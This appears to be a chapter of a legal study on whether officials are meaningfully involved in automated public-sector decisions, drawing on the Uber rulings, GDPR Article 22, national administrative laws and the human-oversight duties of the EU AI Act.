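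The court decided two related cases on the same day, one against Uber and one against Ola, a ride-hailing company based in India. Drivers wanted to know how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability that they were committing fraud. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of their requests. The companies had to disclose which factors they took into account and how much weight each had at an aggregated level. The court rejected their argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything.

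However, the court held that the right to this information applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes, and prefers the broader view that the Austrian regulator took in 2020. The court's narrower reading has the benefit of giving organisations a reason to employ real reviewers, but the people affected learn less about what those reviewers relied on.

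In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order to give the drivers their information and owed 584,000 euros in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The fine of 825 million euros

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automatic deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the AP handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The AP found that these were fully automated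 decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

The French regulator CNIL, which worked with the AP on the case, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). The AP therefore had an easier question to answer than the Court of Appeal, which had to judge the quality of a review that Uber said had taken place.

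Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. Uber has stopped the practices the AP objected to, according to the European Data Protection Board, and its appeal is pending. If the fine is upheld, it will be the second largest under the GDPR so far.

The fine matters for public bodies mainly because it covers temporary blocks. If the software blocks a driver on a Friday, he loses the weekend's fares even if an employee clears him on Monday. A benefits office that suspends payments as soon as a program flags possible fraud, and investigates afterwards, is in much the same position. It would need either a law that authorises the automatic suspension or an official who looks at the case first.

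In another claim against Uber, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its system sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. An employee could not realistically review each of these decisions while the passenger waits, so if the court accepts that they are significant, Uber will have to rely on one of the exceptions.

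All these cases concern a private company that works through contracts, whereas the care agency has statutory powers. The test still applies to the agency, because Article 22 uses the same words for both, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has already examined the role of the employment service's counsellors in a similar way. Respondents to the AP's consultation noted that other legal frameworks may apply to public and private organisations. For public bodies, most of these add duties for the official, such as hearing the applicant or giving reasons. The agency's main advantage is that it can more often point to a statute that permits automation, so it might win the case even if it fails to show that its officials are really involved.

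### Checking airline passengers by hand

The Court of Justice gave its most detailed account of human review in a case about public authorities. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking records to a special unit in each member state. The unit's computers compare the records with databases and with criteria set in advance to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive requires the unit to review every match individually by non-automated means before passing it to the police or another competent authority.

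A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly in its judgment of 21 June 2022 (case C-817/19). It had good reason to care about the reviews, because European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showed that reviewers had found the computer wrong about at least five of every six people it matched.

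The Court held that member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in the relevant crimes and whether the automated processing discriminated. If the review produces no reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on. The unit must also document its reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful. If the human review and the automated result differ, the authorities that receive the results must give preference to the human review.

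The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human intervention or review, because the criteria must be set in advance. Another reason was that opaque software can make it impossible to know why a passenger matched, which would leave the reviewer little to assess. On this view, a system's design may make an official's involvement meaningless, even if the official is diligent and has plenty of time.

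This rule is demanding when measured against the four questions. A person must review the match before it has consequences, and has the power to reject it. The Court also addressed what information the reviewer needs, but not how long a review should take. The judgment interprets a directive on the mass collection of travel data, so it does not bind an agency that awards home care, but it does show how much the Court thinks a serious review involves.

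A match is also easier to review than Ruth's award in one respect, because it is an accusation and the reviewer can look for evidence that supports it. A proposal of nine hours contains no accusation to check and looks reasonable, so nothing prompts the official to ask what is missing.

### The Home Office tool

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It recommends which cases immigration officials should consider next and what action they might take, which can include enforcement against people without permission to stay. The charity Privacy International obtained redacted manuals and impact assessments after a freedom of information dispute that lasted about a year, and published its findings in 2024. The tool uses data including ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions.

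Officials see a recommendation and information the tool has gathered from other Home Office systems. According to the manuals, an official who accepts the recommendation clicks a button and confirms that the other systems are up to date, while one who rejects it must select reasons and write an explanation. Privacy International objected that this design encourages officials to approve whatever the tool recommends, and that the people affected cannot know what part it played in their cases.

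The Home Office answered that IPIC is a rules-based workflow tool that makes enforcement more efficient and does not learn from data as machine-learning systems do. It said a caseworker reviews every recommendation individually, on its merits, and that a person remains responsible for each decision.

The first part of that answer has little bearing on Article 22A, which covers automated processing of any kind. It does help in that the Home Office should be able to tell its officials exactly which rule produced a recommendation. The second part matters legally, but an official can be responsible for a decision without any real involvement in it, as the official in the opening example is for all 400 awards.

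IPIC passes the test of authority because officials can reject a recommendation. Caseworkers presumably know immigration law, and if they can open the full file, they can consider the relevant data. But they may not do so when agreeing is so much less work. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes 20 seconds, rejecting one takes five minutes, and a caseworker has 60 to review. A caseworker who is only slightly uneasy about one of them has an obvious reason to accept it.

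The design is defensible because explanations of rejected recommendations help the Home Office find faults in the tool, and written reasons for every acceptance would take time that officials could spend on difficult cases. But the Home Office then collects evidence that officials thought about a recommendation mostly when they rejected it. For accepted recommendations, which worry critics, it may have only a record of a click. Under the ICO's approach, that would be a problem if acceptance turned out to be routine. Even one sentence of reasons for each acceptance would provide some of the missing evidence.

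The Home Office could also argue that moving a case up a queue is not a significant decision. This is plausible if the official then investigates from scratch, as in the Dutch tax advice. It is much weaker if the tool recommends a particular action and the official takes it. In the EU, the recommendation itself might then count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling. British courts can take that ruling into account but are not bound by it, because the Court of Justice issued it after the UK had left the EU.

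### What can prove that someone was involved

The Uber drivers won because the company could not prove that its human review happened as it described. A public agency that had to prove its own review could use several kinds of records, but none is conclusive.

System logs can show what recommendation the official saw, which documents she opened and whether she changed anything. If she approved Ruth's award without opening the doctor's certificate, she can't have considered all the relevant data. Logs also show how long each file was open. Very short times are strong evidence against real involvement, but long ones prove little, because the official may have left the file open while doing something else. Collecting these times also carries a risk, because managers can use them to press slow officials to speed up.

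Written reasons are better evidence of human involvement if they mention something particular to the case. A note that an applicant's daughter moved abroad in March shows that someone spoke to the applicant or read a letter from them. The sentence "I have considered all the circumstances" could appear on any file. Generative AI has weakened this evidence because it can write fluent, specific reasons from the case documents, and the official may only skim those reasons before signing.

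Manuals and job descriptions can show that officials are allowed to override the system, but not that they feel free to do so. An agency would therefore also want to know how often officials depart from the system's recommendations, which a later chapter examines. It could also test officials directly by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to their queue, with a safeguard to stop the errors from taking effect, and counting how many they catch.

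The agency or its software supplier holds nearly all of this evidence. Ruth has a letter stating that she will get nine hours. She may not even know what to ask for. PPC Land reports that a 2026 AP survey found nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, she is entitled to an explanation of how the system works only if the decision was solely automated, but the agency holds the records that would show whether it was.

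Regulators can examine human involvement more closely because the GDPR lets them demand documents and inspect systems. Under the 2018 guidelines, organisations should also record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it occurs, in the impact assessment they prepare for risky data processing. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested that an organisation's own data protection officer could help check that the involvement is real. The officer would have access to the logs but would be checking their own employer.

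In court, much depends on which side has to prove whether a review took place. The GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply with its principles, and the Court of Appeal in effect took this approach when it held Uber's silence about the reviewers against the company. The lower court had accepted Uber's description of its procedure. If a court accepted the care agency's description in the same way, Ruth would have to prove that no review took place, even though any review would have been done on a computer she has never seen.

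## Laws that let a machine decide alone

An agency may not have to prove that an official took part in its decisions, because Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR lifts the ban on solely automated decisions where EU or national law authorises them and contains suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. A state can therefore remove human decision-makers from a whole class of public decisions by passing a law with safeguards that it writes itself.

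Article 22(3) is more specific, but it covers only decisions based on a contract or consent, not those authorised by law. It requires the organisation to offer at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision. The text therefore guarantees these safeguards to someone refused by a bank's computer, but not to someone refused by a benefits computer. This is odd, because the police data directive requires a right to human intervention where a law authorises the decision.

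Recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble narrows the gap by saying that the safeguards should include human intervention in any case. The Court of Justice relied on it in SCHUFA when it described what an authorising law has to contain. But the Court was answering a different question, and some official guidance is still weaker. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* tells the public that the safeguards "may include" a right to human intervention.

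Even on the Court's reading, a human gets involved only after the decision, and only if someone asks. The public-sector part of Article 22 therefore mainly requires lawmakers to authorise the automation openly instead of leaving it to an agency's internal memo. The authorising law can be a regulation rather than an act of parliament if the national constitution allows it. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as health data. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and again with safeguards. Ruth's application includes a doctor's certificate, so this rule would apply to her.

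### Keeping discretion for officials

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets a machine issue an administrative act alone only if another law permits it for that kind of decision and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). The road traffic act, for example, permits it for registering a car online.

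An authority has a "margin of judgement" only where the courts leave it the last word on an evaluative question, such as the mark for an exam, and German courts seldom do so. If the question is whether a publican is "reliable" enough for a licence, judges assume there is one right answer and work it out afresh. The reliability test therefore involves no margin of judgement in law, and section 35a would not stop a legislature from giving it to a computer, although few people would call the test mechanical.

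Tax offices and social security bodies have looser rules. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, a tax office may assess tax entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code applies the same test to benefits. Neither provision mentions discretion. Under both, whether a computer may decide alone depends on the individual case, whereas under section 35a it depends on the type of decision. The Fiscal Code expressly names one reason for an official to handle a case, which is that the taxpayer has written something in the free-text field of the return. The Social Code obliges the authority to consider relevant facts that a claimant has supplied, even if the automated procedure would not have picked them up.

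Ruth might do better under these looser rules than under section 35a. A free-text field that sends the file to an official would be a simple way to take her daughter's departure into account, but only if she wrote something in it. Among tax returns where the field is empty, a risk-management program selects most of those that need attention, so the program largely determines when an official looks. The Fiscal Code also requires the tax authorities to send a sufficient random sample to officials, who can then find what the program misses.

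The German government wants more automation. According to the industry association Bitkom, the Bundesregierung's *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (2025) includes a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts. Parliament has so far not changed section 35a. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) amended the Administrative Procedure Act in May 2026, but the changes mostly concern electronic documents and early consultation on building projects. The Bundesregierung (2026) planned to put a further reform of the act before the cabinet in the last quarter of the year. Migration offices may get their own law. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) justifies the use of AI there by rising applications, too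 few staff and inconsistent practice.

Another German plan contains little about computers but could matter more to people affected by automated decisions. In the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, the federal and state governments agreed to limit the internal objection procedure to cases where a statute expressly provides for it, starting at the end of 2027. In much of Germany, people can currently ask the authorities to reconsider an automated decision before going to court. Without that step, the first person to look at the case may be a judge. The change concerns the statute for the general administrative courts, and most tax and social security disputes follow other statutes.

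The same plan would make approval by silence the default. A permit would count as granted if the authority did not answer a complete application within three months, unless a special law said otherwise. Neither a human nor a machine would then decide the application. The applicant is unlikely to object, but a neighbour opposed to a new workshop, for example, might want someone to have considered the noise.

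In 2023, Finland added a chapter to its Administrative Procedure Act that sets out when an authority may automate decisions. An authority may automate a decision if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration. If part of the matter does require it, the decision may be automated once an official has assessed that part. The system must follow rules that people wrote in advance, and a private individual must generally be able to request reconsideration free of charge.

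The second option would suit Ruth's application. A program could check her age and address, an official could decide how much help she needs, and the program could then issue the award. The Finnish test also covers the publican's reliability, because it depends on what the matter requires and not on how the courts classify the power. Its weakness is that the authority that wants to automate decides what the matter requires.

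### Keeping the second look for officials

France relies more on what happens after the decision. In 2018, senators challenged a bill that let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation, and that with self-learning algorithms the administration would not know which rules it had applied. The constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the provision in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). It reasoned that the algorithm would assess the individual's situation under rules and criteria the public body had set in advance, and that the bill did not permit the use of any rules outside existing law.

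The court pointed to three conditions. First, the decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If the administration cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it cannot use the algorithm as the only basis for a decision. This is stricter than the later Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which only requires trade secrets to be weighed case by case. Second, the person must be able to appeal to the administration, which then has to decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm. Third, the algorithm cannot use sensitive data, so a French care agency could not automate Ruth's award if the system used her medical information.

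The ruling also restricts machine learning but does not ban it. A public body must control its algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. A model that learns from old cases but stays fixed once officials have approved it does not revise its own rules, though it might still fail the duty to explain. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale proposed that duty in nearly the same words and gave deep learning as an example of what it would exclude. Language models can now write a fluent explanation of almost any result, but that explanation may not describe how the result came about.

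A French applicant who appeals is thus entitled to have a person, or at least something besides the algorithm, play a part in the decision. Austria may go further. An Austrian official must currently approve every written decision, even if a computer produces thousands at once, and a decision without that approval has no legal effect. A 2026 ministry draft would remove this requirement in suitable matters. According to Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, people could opt out when the procedure begins and have an official decide from the start. Those who did not could object afterwards, which would cancel the automated decision and oblige an official to make a new one.

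The opt-out is unusual because it lets people choose a human decision-maker before the decision takes effect, without requiring one in every case. It costs little if most people are happy with an automated decision. But people have to choose before they know the result, and Ruth has no particular reason to suspect that a computer will miss something. The draft would require authorities to publish which matters they automate, but this would help advice centres more than Ruth.

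The explanatory notes rely on a 1987 ruling by Austria's Constitutional Court on what it then called "computer decisions". The court held that the constitution does not require a decision to originate in the mind of a particular official, but the authority named in the decision must have a determining influence on the process. A fixed-rule program meets this condition fairly easily, because the head of the authority can approve the program and thereby all its results. The notes concede that machine learning meets it less easily.

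epicenter.works' *Offener Brief AVG*, an open letter from an Austrian digital rights group, accepts full automation for clearly defined, low-risk mass procedures that follow rules. It objects that the reform does not distinguish these well enough from decisions by language models. In epicenter.works' *Beilage Offener Brief*, the group adds that the government's bill would let the highest authorities choose the permitted areas by regulation, with no statutory exclusion for matters that are sensitive for fundamental rights. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, wants final responsibility to lie with a human being and not merely with "the authority".

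Italy's general law on AI, Law 132 of 2025, lets public administrations use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible. A person must therefore act before the decision takes effect and must have power over the outcome. The law also requires administrations to take organisational and training measures, but it does not limit how many files one official may handle in a day. Sole responsibility gives the official a reason to check the machine's proposal, but if she has 36 seconds for each file, it mostly determines who is blamed.

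The Italian rule covers AI, so it may not cover a simple fixed-rule program. Case law partly fills this gap. In a 2019 case about an algorithm that had assigned schoolteachers to posts, Italy's highest administrative court held that a human must be able to check an algorithmic decision and, if necessary, reject it.

### The British reversal

Until February 2026, a British public body could fully automate a significant decision only under the same exceptions as its European counterparts. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, data protection law now permits such decisions unless a specific restriction applies. *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the result as permission with safeguards.

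Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires an organisation to give people information about the solely automated decisions it has made about them, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards expressly cover decisions authorised by law, which makes them firmer in that respect than the European text. A benefits claimant in the EU has to rely on a recital and a passage from the SCHUFA judgment to obtain human intervention in such a decision.

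The old British law was more precise about such decisions. A public body had to notify the person in writing, and the person then had a month to ask the body either to reconsider or to make a new decision that was not solely automated. Article 22C contains no deadlines. Article 22D allows but does not require ministers to make regulations that set out how and when organisations must provide the safeguards, add further safeguards, and rule out measures that ministers consider inadequate. Both houses of Parliament must approve these regulations, which cannot amend Article 22C itself.

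Article 22B keeps tighter conditions for sensitive data. If a significant decision rests even partly on such data, an organisation may fully automate it if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing of personal data behind it. Without that consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If Ruth lived in Britain and the system used her medical certificate, her care agency would still have to meet one of these conditions. The reversal makes more difference to a parking permit or a council tax discount.

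Article 22B also forbids solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using data. Public authorities cannot use that ground for their official tasks anyway.

The Act has separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person does not have to request this reconsideration, and may never learn of it or of the original decision. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Even an unused opportunity takes the decision outside the rule, so the statute in effect permits nominal compliance.

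The government argued that the old Article 22 was hard to interpret and discouraged organisations from automating even harmless decisions. It expected clearer permission, with safeguards, to support growth and improve public services. The argument has some merit, since requiring an official to approve 600 parking permit renewals takes up her morning without protecting anyone.

Campaign groups including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group opposed the change while the bill was in Parliament. Their main complaint was that it shifts the burden to individuals, who have to discover that a machine made the decision and then take action. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives this complaint some support, finding that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. The committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused"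 and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Article 22C does require organisations to inform people, but the information concerns decisions already taken, and a claimant whose payment has stopped may not read a privacy notice closely.

The reversal probably changes less for public bodies than for companies. A company can generally do what the law does not forbid, but a public body also needs a legal power to make the decision. Permission under data protection law does not settle whether a computer may exercise that power.

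### Turning discretion into rules

The German and Finnish rules assume that someone can separate decisions that need judgement from those that do not. Even a decision that seems suitable for automation can need judgement. Ruth's entitlement to some care, for example, depends only on her age, her residence and a doctor's certificate. Her age is easy to establish, but her residence may not be. If she starts spending January to March abroad with her daughter, whether she is still a resident depends on where her home is, how long she stays away and perhaps what she intends to do next year. Somebody has to decide that before the rule can apply.

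A program can take an applicant's address from a population register, which will be correct for most people. But the program is then applying a slightly different rule, under which everyone on the register is a resident. The difference affects only the few people whose circumstances do not match their records, and they are also the people most likely to need an official. A decision is therefore safe to automate only if the law fixes the outcome and the available data establish the facts. The German duty to consider what the claimant says and the Finnish test of what the matter requires both take account of this. Section 35a alone does not, because it concerns only the legal power.

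Her weekly hours are a harder case, since the statute leaves them to the agency's discretion. The agency might write a table that gives four hours to anyone over 80, three more to people who cannot climb stairs and two more to those who live alone. A simple program could then calculate every award. Parlament Österreich reports a view in legal scholarship that would allow this, under which an authority can automate a discretionary decision if it can fix in advance, by regulation or internal instruction, how it will use its discretion. Officials often work from such tables already, and two applicants with the same needs would at least get the same hours.

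English courts accept policies of this sort if the authority remains willing to hear new points. In the 1960s the Board of Trade could give companies grants for new equipment, but it refused them for any item that cost less than 25 pounds. British Oxygen had spent more than four million pounds on gas cylinders that cost about 20 pounds each. The House of Lords upheld the policy in 1970. Lord Reid had no objection to it as long as the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

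A program could apply the 25-pound limit without error and still not meet Lord Reid's condition, because somebody must be able to hear that a company has bought 200,000 cheap items and decide whether this justifies an exception. A language model could now help by flagging a letter from Ruth that mentions something the table does not cover and passing it to an official. The model would not need the power to decide, and the agency could keep the table for everyone else. Whether this worked would depend on how often the model missed such letters.

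German law is stricter, at least on the natural reading of section 35a. Under that section, a decision can be automated only if it involves no discretion, and an agency cannot remove a discretion the legislature gave it by writing a table for its own use. The legislature can remove it by putting the table into the statute. Fixed rules would then determine the hours, so the decision could be automated in Germany, and members of parliament would have debated the figures in public. But the statute would bind officials as well as the computer. If the table gave Ruth nine hours, an official who telephoned her and heard about her daughter could not award eleven, and neither could a tribunal.

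## Human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) covers systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written, and the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* also says that not every automated decision-making system is covered. The care agency's present system is covered because it learned from ten years of past awards. If the legislature put a table of care hours into the statute, a program that applied the table would probably fall outside the Act.

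The Act works much like product safety law. It places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and some on the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own software is both provider and deployer. The duty of human oversight applies only to high-risk systems.

### Which public decisions are high-risk

Annex III to the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 5(a) covers systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or that grant, reduce or reclaim them. Other points cover school and university admissions, the marking of students' work and the ranking of emergency calls. In policing, the list includes estimates of a person's risk of reoffending or of becoming a victim. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives the example of software that analyses police reports and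 victims' statements in domestic violence cases. Its *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists four high-risk uses, including helping officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Systems that help judges interpret the facts and the law are also high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. They classify as high-risk a system that local authorities use to distribute limited home-care hours among eligible people, which is almost exactly Ruth's case. They also include a program that flags benefit claims for a fraud investigation, even though an official then takes over, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. By contrast, the Dutch data protection authority's advice on tax and benefits treated selection for a check as a fairly minor step if an official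 handled what followed. The AI Act therefore applies to some steps that Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover.

The list is exhaustive, and it does not mention tax assessments or ordinary permits. The Act's preamble also says that administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that biased tools for scoring permit and licence applications can restrict people's rights. In response, the regulation lets the organisations that build or use those tools process sensitive data to look for bias, but it does not require anyone to look for it or to oversee the tools.

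Adding an official does not change a system's classification under the AI Act. The European Commission reasons that a human cannot alter the system's intended purpose, and that because the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, oversight cannot also exempt them from that category. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once an official is meaningfully involved. A supplier who tells the care agency that its product "only advises" may therefore be right under the GDPR, but the product is still high-risk under the Act.

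### The exemption for minor tasks

A listed system can escape the category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the four situations in which this exemption is available:

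- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a human has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. "Profiling" has the same meaning as in the GDPR. Ruth's system profiles her by using her age and medical certificate to estimate how much help she needs, so its supplier could not exempt it by calling the nine hours a preparatory suggestion.

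In its draft examples, the European Commission draws fine distinctions between exempt and high-risk systems. A chatbot is exempt if it tells a case handler the applicant's age, but high-risk if it answers legal questions about the applicant's entitlement to care. Software that translates applications is exempt. So is software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

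That condition is unlikely to hold, since an agency buys a summarising tool mainly so that officials can read less. If a doctor's letter mentions on its third page that Ruth can no longer lift a saucepan and the summary leaves this out, an official who relies on the summary has no reason to look for it. The tool has then greatly influenced the award without recommending anything. Choosing which medical findings to include also comes close to evaluating a person's health, so the profiling limit might apply to some of these tools after all.

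Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a supplier cannot avoid the Act's requirements by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless. If the modules together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as one system. It applies the same approach to AI agents that pass tasks to one another.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. Under the 2026 amendments, the register entry must still name the condition the provider relies on, but no longer has to summarise why the provider thinks it applies. An advice centre that suspects a mistake therefore has little information with which to check the provider's decision.

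### What the provider has to build

Article 14 sets out the duty of oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces its wording as of July 2026. The first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The second says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Such misuse arguably includes an official approving all of a system's proposals without reading them.

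The third paragraph requires the measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It lets a provider build a measure into the software, for example by hiding the nine hours until the official has entered her own estimate. The provider can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as telephoning every applicant whose proposed hours are well below the average for their age. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so such an instruction could oblige the agency to have someone call Ruth. It is odd that a software supplier can decide whether the agency has to do this, and a supplier competing for the agency's contract has some reason to write instructions that require little of it.

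The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". This includes understanding the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. In Ruth's case, the most useful limitation to know would be that the form has no field for recent changes in the household, because an official could then ask about them.

The person overseeing the system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act singles out systems that give people recommendations for their decisions. Legislation rarely names a psychological problem so directly. But the duty covers only awareness, so a provider might try to meet it with a training video or a yellow banner on the screen. A later chapter takes up the empirical question of whether awareness changes what officials do.

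The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. For example, a screen might show that living alone added two hours to the proposal and being able to climb stairs took off three, so the official would at least know which facts to check.

The ability that could help Ruth most is to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Software that accepts only nine hours would not meet this requirement. The Act does not specify how easy an override must be, so it may permit a design like the Home Office's, which requires an explanation only for rejecting the output. A regulator could argue that such a design prevents the effective oversight required by the first paragraph, though this argument is untested.

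Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. This requirement suits a robot arm better than a benefits system, because applications still need decisions after the system stops. If the agency has laid off most of its assessors, stopping the system may leave 4,000 people waiting for care. A safe state for such a system would have to include officials who can take over the files.

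### What the agency has to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Assigning someone who lacks the necessary competence or authority breaches the AI Act. The EU's data protection authorities also include competence and authority in their test of meaningful involvement, but an organisation that fails that test only loses the argument that a human was meaningfully involved.

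The article does not mention time. "Support" might include adequate time, since an official with 36 seconds for each file has little support, but the next paragraph preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. An agency could cite that paragraph to defend its staffing levels. The Act also does not specify who the overseer is, so the agency might choose the officials who handle individual awards, or one supervisor who watches the monthly averages.

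The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty that applies to all AI systems. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) remains stricter for overseers of high-risk systems, who must have the necessary competence.

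Several of the deployer's other duties make oversight easier to check from outside. The agency must tell Ruth that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about her. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The agency may already have deleted those logs if a tribunal hears her case in the eighth month, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer storage. A public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe how it will carry out the oversight measures.

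### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring a human in every case. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The provider's measures must ensure that the deployer does not act on a match or base a decision on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

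Suppose a town's swimming pools use facial recognition to find visitors the council has banned, and a camera matches a man at the entrance with a photograph on the list. Before anyone turns him away, two trained employees must each compare the images and confirm the match, and either can reject it. The paragraph doesn't specify how long they should take. Requiring separate checks makes it harder for one employee to simply accept the other's judgment. The second check helps less if both look at the same blurred picture, because whatever misled the software and the first employee may also mislead the second.

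Under the text of Annex III in Statewatch's *Annex I*, the rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. It therefore does not apply to a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their own passport.

A broader exception lifts the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law deems it disproportionate. Without such a law, the police must follow the rule, but public authorities are most likely to use the technology in these fields, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

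Other provisions preserve some protection for people in those fields. Article 5(3) bars any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based solely on the output of a live identification system that police use in a public place. Article 26(10) applies the same limit when police run recorded images through a system later. Both provisions use the word "solely", so courts may face the same arguments about token human involvement they have faced under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 5 also bans using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality traits, but it allows software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

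### An explanation instead of a human

The Act does not require a person to make each decision. The European Commission's draft examples include a system that processes an application for social benefits, cross-checks external databases and generates the eligibility decision itself. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk, so the Act permits it if it meets the requirements for high-risk systems. A supervisor who monitors the system and can stop it might be enough to meet the oversight requirement, even if no official reads any applications. The GDPR still applies, so its Article 22 may prohibit the arrangement or require a law that authorises it.

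Article 86 of the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

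Unlike the GDPR's right, this one also applies to decisions that are only partly automated. Ruth could ask what part the system played even if an official set her hours after looking at its proposal. The answer might be that the system proposed nine hours and the official accepted the figure without contacting her. She would need evidence like this to show that the official's involvement was nominal.

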